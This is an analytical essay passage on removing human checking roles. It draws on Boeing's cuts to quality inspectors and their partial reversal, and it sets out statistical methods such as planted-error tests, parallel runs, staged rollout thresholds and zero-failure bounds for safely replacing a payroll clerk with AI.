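In December 2018, Boeing told its machinists' union that it would eliminate thousands of quality checks. It had just over 3,000 inspectors in the Seattle area, who gave each job on an aircraft a second check and signed it off. Boeing planned to cut about 450 of their positions in 2019 and perhaps as many again in 2020, according to *Boeing revamps quality control* (Gates, 2019).

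Boeing argued, reasonably, for preventing defects instead of finding them afterwards, for example by redesigning electrical connectors so that nobody could join the wrong wires. On the 787, a mechanic used to measure the gaps around 120 bolts by trial and error and write the results in a ledger. A new electronic probe measured the gaps more accurately and recorded them automatically. Inspectors kept checking every aircraft until the company's data showed few defects, then switched to occasional checks.

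Boeing's vice president of quality also said that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects. Even at that rate, mechanics would have to leave 87 percent fewer defects to do as well without inspectors. Boeing's data showed that defects fell 20 percent overall between 2017 and 2018. The fall may have been much larger for jobs with new tools, but an average across whole aircraft can't show which inspections had become unnecessary.

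Even the 20 percent figure was disputed. The union said managers were pressing inspectors to have defects fixed without recording them. The FAA substantiated a complaint that employees had reworked wiring without recording the work, which Boeing called an isolated case.

Two inspectors told Gates about checks that had already ended in some areas. Nobody verified that mechanics had drilled holes accurately, and mechanics could close up part of an aircraft without a final inspection. Inspectors had also stopped checking the bolts on a fixture used to lift fuselage panels by crane. Boeing had added that check more than a decade earlier, after a bolt gave way and the crane almost dropped a panel.

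The FAA had objected to similar changes in 2016 and 2017. In a 2021 letter, it told Boeing that the company's procedures for deciding which inspections an aircraft needed were inadequate. It found no process that explained how business decisions justified removing mandatory inspections, and that Boeing had given inspection authority to mechanics without the right training or certification. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) reports these details.

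Boeing restored some of the inspections it had removed. IAM, the machinists' union, reports that the company brought back checks on thousands of holes that require very precise drilling and recalled many laid-off inspectors. The union had negotiated access to data on the removed inspections and the right to propose restoring them. A whistleblower told Senate investigators in 2024 that Boeing had probably restored many inspections but that some work still went uninspected. The whistleblower also alleged that mechanics in South Carolina who worked side by side could agree to inspect each other's work.

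*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024) shows that quality problems persisted. Over 45 percent of the FAA's audit findings concerned two of the 15 elements it audits in Boeing's quality system: manufacturing process control, and inspection and testing. This doesn't prove that the cuts caused the problems, some of which predated them. The Senate memo doesn't attribute any accident to the missing inspections or estimate how many defects they would have caught.

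### What differed

| | Flight engineers | Second mammogram readers | Boeing inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone listed what the role did? | Yes, in federal rules and in years of argument | Yes, and it was mainly one task | Records existed for each inspection, but the FAA found the method for choosing which to remove inadequate |
| Who measured the outcome? | Government accident investigators | Researchers in a randomized trial | Mostly Boeing, using disputed defect counts |
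| Did a second person remain? | Yes | Only for the riskiest scans, though a radiologist read them all | Often not, because mechanics verified their own work |
| Could the change be reversed? | Regulators had the power, but adding a third seat and panel would have been expensive | Easily, by sending scans to a second radiologist | Yes, but it took years of pressure and meant recalling inspectors |

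The most important factor may be whether the people removing a role can influence the measurements used to judge the change. An airline can't easily hide a crash, and a radiologist has no control over whether a patient's cancer appears a year later. At Boeing, the managers who wanted fewer inspections also influenced how many defects the inspectors wrote down. Removing an inspector also removes someone who records defects, so the recorded count can fall even when quality gets worse.

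Removing a role can work even when the change is hard to reverse. It would have been expensive for airlines to put flight engineers into aircraft designed without them, but the change worked because the evidence came before most of those aircraft entered service. An organization with weaker evidence needs to be able to restore the role more easily.

### Finding hidden work before removing a role

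Suppose a payroll office wants AI to replace a clerk who reviews 4,000 payments a month. Someone should first watch the clerk work, as researchers did with prescription clerks, and compare what happens with the written procedure. The observation should cover the end of the month, holidays and any late shifts, because visits at regular hours can miss some of the work. The inspector general found that FAA inspectors auditing Boeing rarely came outside the weekday first shift, so they missed jobs, such as pressurizing the aircraft, that Boeing did when fewer workers were around.

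People also behave differently when the result affects their jobs. In a 1960s study by United Airlines and ALPA, the third crew member spotted more air traffic than either pilot. McLucas and colleagues gave this finding little weight because everyone in the cockpit had a stake in the outcome. A payroll office could reduce the problem by observing the clerk's work before it announces any cuts, or by guaranteeing them another job.

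The clerk could then spend a month logging each time they change, stop, question or chase a payment. Each entry should include what looked wrong, how the clerk knew and what would probably have happened otherwise. Suppose the log has 60 entries. In 45, the clerk used information already in the payroll system, such as last month's hours, so software might do the same. In the other 15, the clerk remembered a phone call or knew that a manager was on leave. The office has to find another way to handle those 15 or accept the errors.

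The log must also count payments where the clerk did nothing. The FAA's audit database recorded a manufacturing process only if an inspector had found something wrong with it, so the agency couldn't calculate how often the processes it checked had failed.

Logging records only the errors the clerk catches. To measure how many are missed, the office can give the clerk and the AI the same files containing planted errors. If the AI catches 95 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 89 and 98 percent. The test should include wrong information, missing information, and requests the AI should refuse, such as an order to pay someone who has no contract. The simulated failures on the DC-9-80 served a similar purpose. But planted errors test only for problems somebody has thought of.

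### Running both systems, then withdrawing staff

Next, the office can run the old and new systems in parallel. The clerk and the AI each review the same payments without seeing the other's answers, and a third person investigates every disagreement, since either could be wrong. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both make, which matters if their errors are correlated. The office can find some of these mistakes by checking a random sample of the payments on which the clerk and the AI agree.

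Running the old and new systems in parallel is expensive because the employer pays for both, so it is tempting to skip when a project is late, as Canada did when it cancelled the pilot of its Phoenix payroll system. Alternating between the two is cheaper. The FAA, which had taken over final approval of each new 737 MAX and 787 from Boeing, tested whether to hand the work back by having the two organizations approve aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months with comparable findings, it returned the responsibility to Boeing in July but continued its own inspections (FAA, 2026).

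Alternating doesn't show how each organization would have judged the same aircraft, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two. But it keeps the old system working and staffed until the comparison is complete.

An AI system can also change after the test. The maker of the mammography software released a newer version, which gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the Norwegian cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1 percent. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 percent of interval cancers. An organization can check with little effort whether an update has made anything worse by running old cases through each new version.

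If the parallel run goes well, the office can withdraw people in stages, perhaps starting with a tenth of the payments. *Augmentation or erosion* summarizes an early safety analysis of 80,033 women by MASAI's researchers. Cancer detection had not declined by then, but the researchers had to wait longer to count interval cancers.

For each stage, managers should decide before they see any results how many errors would make them reverse the change. Suppose the office currently makes 2 serious errors per 1,000 payments, and the first stage covers 5,000 payments. It should expect about 10 errors if the error rate stays the same, and might decide to return to human review if there are 17 or more. Assuming that errors occur independently, the office would reverse the change only about 3 percent of the time if the error rate had stayed the same, and about 78 percent of the time if the AI had doubled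 it.

A lower threshold would catch more real problems but cause more false alarms. Whatever the threshold, the plan works only if someone audits the payments thoroughly enough to find the errors, and if the employer has kept the clerk available to return instead of dismissing them.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Sometimes a trial finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

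(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Any rate above the bound would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

| Clean cases | Failure rates that the trial rules out | Failures still possible in a year of 48,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | Up to 480 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | Up to 48 |
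| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Up to about 5 |

A run of 3,000 payments without a failure is still compatible with almost one failure a week. The true rate could be far lower, but the trial is too small to show that. If one of the 3,000 payments fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630.

Errors may not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 payments fall under ten union agreements, and the most likely failure is that the AI misreads an agreement and gets every payment under it wrong. The trial then amounts to ten tests instead of 3,000. Even if the AI passes all ten, it could still misread as many as 26 percent of agreements (the 3/*n* shortcut gives 30 percent, but it is less accurate for such small numbers).

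A payment should also count as "clean" only if someone checked it, not just because nobody complained. If the checkers would notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The same arithmetic shows that one year without a fatal accident proves little. American airlines had no fatal accidents in more than four million scheduled passenger flights in 1980, and two-person crews flew about 42 percent of departures. Those roughly 1.7 million flights could rule out only rates above 1.8 fatal accidents per million, while the usual rate in the 1970s was below one per million. McLucas and colleagues needed the ten-year comparison because the 1980 record was consistent with two-person crews being safer, equally safe or more dangerous.

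### Refusals and emergencies

All these methods work best for things that happen often. Suppose a payroll clerk refuses an improper order once every ten years on average. A three-month trial has only about a 2.5 percent chance of including a refusal, and the office would have to watch for 30 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

A trial would still miss the clerk's deterrent effect, because it can't record the improper orders that managers don't give while the clerk is there. Testers can plant improper requests to see whether the AI complies, but this won't show how many more such requests managers will make once the clerk has gone. People are also likely to behave well during a trial because they know they are being recorded.

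Emergencies are easier to rehearse. The office can simulate a payroll system failure the day before payday, or a fraudster impersonating an executive, and see whether the remaining staff cope. It can ask long-serving employees about the worst day they remember. It can look up why each check exists before dropping it, since an inspector who has found nothing wrong with the crane bolts for ten years might not know that the check was introduced after a panel nearly fell.

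People who rehearse soon after the change still remember how to do the work by hand. If their skills fade, the same exercise could go badly three years later, so the office would need to repeat it.

An employer has to decide who bears the burden of proof when events are too rare to test. EASA requires a second pilot until someone shows that one pilot is as safe as two. That standard would be excessive for a clerk who formats invoices, whose mistakes are minor and easy to correct. It makes more sense for someone who can stop a large payment or call an ambulance. An employer could let AI do most of that person's routine work but still require a person to approve the largest payments, and give the approver the authority to refuse and a way to report the request outside the chain of command.
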